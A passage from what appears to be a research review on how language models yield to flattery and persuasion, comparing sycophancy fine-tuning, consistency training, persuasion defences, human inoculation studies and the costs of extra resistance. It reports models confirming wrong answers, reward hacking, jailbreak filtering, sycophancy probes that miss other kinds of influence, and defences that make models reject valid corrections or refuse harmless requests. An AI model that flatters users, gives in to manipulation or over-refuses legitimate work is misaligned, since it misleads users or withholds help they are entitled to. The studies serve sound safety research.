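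Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested whether reducing sycophancy also makes models refuse more harmful requests. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 base models on flattering replies. In some runs, they added an internal feature linked to flattery to the model's activations during training, so that the model would learn less flattery itself, and removed the feature before testing. In the largest model, sycophancy was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, but refusals of plainly worded harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points. In the smallest, sycophancy was 43.0 points lower and refusals fell by 7.1 points.

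The results were different when the same harmful requests came with an appeal to trust, praise, dependence or disappointment.

| Model | Change in refusals after ordinary fine-tuning on flattery | Change when the feature was added in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | −7.8 points | +17.6 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −25.3 points | +14.5 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −27.7 points | +26.4 points |

The middle column compares the fine-tuned model with the original, and the last column compares the two kinds of fine-tuning. Models that flattered less also resisted social pressure more, even though the training used flattering replies and the test measured refusals. This is some of the better evidence for a general weakness to social pressure, separate from a model's willingness to grant harmful requests. But in the two larger models, the method only repaired damage from the flattery training. Fine-tuning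 on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so flattery may not have caused all of that damage. Wang and colleagues also selected which trained versions to report, and some of the training recipes were exploratory.

### When a model's plain answers are already bad

Consistency training relies on the model behaving well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on conversations in which users gave correct answers to maths problems and the assistant confirmed them. The models learned to confirm wrong answers as well. Activation matching then raised sycophancy by 18.8 points on average and lowered it in only two of 20 runs. Output matching raised it by 10.0 points, but the effect varied too much between runs to distinguish it clearly from chance.

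In these models, the replies to clean prompts were often sycophantic already, so the training reinforced the sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues had started with ordinary assistants, whose replies to such prompts were mostly sound. The same two methods cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani also tested several other kinds of consistency training. Across nearly all of their runs, scores for complying with harmful requests rose from almost zero to 0.11 on average, which a developer who checked only the targeted failure would have missed.

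### Training against many strategies at once

A developer can also avoid relying on transfer by training on every known tactic. Huang and colleagues did this in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, with six models and yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech. Over four rounds, a persuader argued for the wrong answer using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. Six strategies modified these appeals. Two presented the source as a fellow group member or a supervisor, two made the message polite or added statistics to it, and two used a system prompt to give the receiving model low self-esteem or a confirmation bias.

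The table shows the percentage of questions on which persuasion didn't turn a right answer into a wrong one, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | Plain appeals | Group member | Supervisor | Polite | Statistics | Low self-esteem | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 72 | 74 | 68 | 69 | 66 | 52 | 74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49 | 44 | 44 | 56 | 51 | 50 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32 | 29 | 27 | 42 | 38 | 31 | 32 |
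| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 18 | 13 | 21 | 19 | 18 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 38 | 41 | 40 | 38 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4o mini did best and Llama 3.2 3B did worst under every strategy, as we would expect if susceptibility were general. The models in between were less consistent. Presenting the persuader as a supervisor made Llama 3.3 70B more likely to yield and Mistral 7B much less likely, although the two had done about equally well against plain appeals. Results for the six strategies probably look more alike than results for separate tactics would, because all six modified the same four appeals. The low self-esteem strategy worked best on average, but it relied on a system prompt, which an ordinary user usually can't change.

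Asking models to state their confidence, as a defence against persuasion, lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, but the effect varied by model. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by 18.7 points on average, whereas Mistral 7B's rose by 36.3 points on general-knowledge questions with plain appeals.

Huang and colleagues then compared two more defences. One was an instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The other was fine-tuning on 400 cases in which persuasion had succeeded, paired with replies that identified the rhetorical tactic and resisted it.

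| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o mini almost impossible to persuade but hardly affected the Llama models. One reason may be that Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for GPT-4o mini and a lighter method for the others. A one-sentence instruction gave GPT-4o mini most of the same benefit.

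The fine-tuning data mixed all the strategies, so the experiment can't show whether protection extends to a strategy the model wasn't trained on. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini still had 94.2% accuracy before any persuasion. But the experiment didn't include valid corrections, so the model's near-perfect resistance could partly be a tendency to reject any correction.

### Inoculation in people

Psychologists have studied whether protection against one argument extends to others since the early 1960s, when William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to disease through vaccination. An inoculation message warns people that someone will challenge their view, shows them a weak form of the challenge, and refutes it. The later challenge may use the refuted argument or a new one.

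*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) combined 54 tests and found that inoculated people resisted later attacks better than untreated people, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Protection against new arguments wasn't significantly weaker than protection against arguments the inoculation had refuted. Inoculation can also protect attitudes on related topics. Parker, Ivanov and Compton (2012) found that a message defending students' negative attitudes toward unprotected sex also made them more resistant to persuasion about binge drinking.

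These results only partly answer the question about language models, because a new argument or topic isn't a new tactic. They suggest that warning and practice can teach something broader than a list of rebuttals. In people, this broader protection may come from a feeling of threat that motivates them to defend their views, and it isn't clear that a model has anything similar.

Newer inoculation programmes teach people to spot manipulation techniques, often through games about fake news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed several studies of these games and found that players became more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. A model trained only to resist persuasion could likewise reject more claims without getting better at judging them, and a test that used only false claims would not reveal this.

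### What each view recommends

If susceptibility is general, developers should start from a robust model and train a stable disposition to check claims before accepting them. This plan takes the least work because testing a small sample of tactics is enough, and it suits broad instructions like the one Huang and colleagues used. The risk is that the model may give in to a tactic the sample missed, such as a mild challenge when it has only faced opposing opinions.

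If each tactic exploits a separate weakness, developers need a test and a patch for each one. A patch can be quick to make. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues took one example of each type of jailbreak, had a model write many variations, and trained a filter on them. Attack success fell more than 240-fold for those types and more than 15-fold for a set of attacks that differed from the examples. But a filter suits jailbreaks better than sycophancy. It can block a dangerous request outright, but a user who flatters the model while asking about history should still get an answer.

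Monitoring might also need adjusting for each tactic. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested a probe that detects sycophancy from a model's activations. The probe worked on new questions, paraphrases and another dataset, but with the original cut-off it did no better than chance on different kinds of influence. Fixes can also interfere with one another. In one case, training against distress made jailbreaks more successful.

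If the shared-threshold view is right, developers should make models hold correct answers more firmly and test them with the strongest tactic they can find. If that tactic fails, weaker ones should fail too. Ordinary training already does part of this. Yao and colleagues found that post-training changes how firmly a model holds an answer far more than it changes how far a claim moves the model. The benefit can still be uneven, as it was for bribery in the 56-model study.

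The strongest tactic is also hard to identify. Islam and colleagues found that the ranking of tactics changed when the pressure moved to a later message. Combining strong tactics doesn't reliably make a stronger one. When Huang and colleagues combined the most effective source, message and receiver strategies, GPT-4o mini's resistance on general-knowledge questions fell from 64.5% under the best single strategy to 49.4%, but Mistral 7B's rose from 11.1% to 48.1%. A test that used only the combination would have made Mistral look far safer than it was. Developers who follow this plan should therefore test several strong tactics separately, both in single messages and in conversations.

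### What resistance costs

Whether extra resistance is worth having depends on how often the user is right. Let $v$ be the share of challenges that are valid. Suppose a defence makes a model abandon right answers $a$ percentage points less often and accept valid corrections $c$ points less often. If both mistakes are equally bad, the defence helps only when

$$(1-v)\,a > v\,c.$$

When Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only to resist, $a$ was 90 and $c$ was 85 on knowledge questions, so the training would do more good than harm only if fewer than about 51% of challenges were valid. A maths tutor whose students are usually mistaken might meet that condition, but a coding assistant might not, because a programmer who says the code doesn't work has often just run it.

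The same calculation applies to refusals. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, output matching cut the jailbreak success rate by 64.9 percentage points, but it also cut the share of harmless, jailbreak-like requests that the model answered by 25.0 points. If answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one were equally bad, this would be worthwhile only if more than about 28% of jailbreak-like requests were harmful. Answering a harmful request is usually much worse, which lowers the threshold. If it were ten times worse, the threshold would be about 4%.
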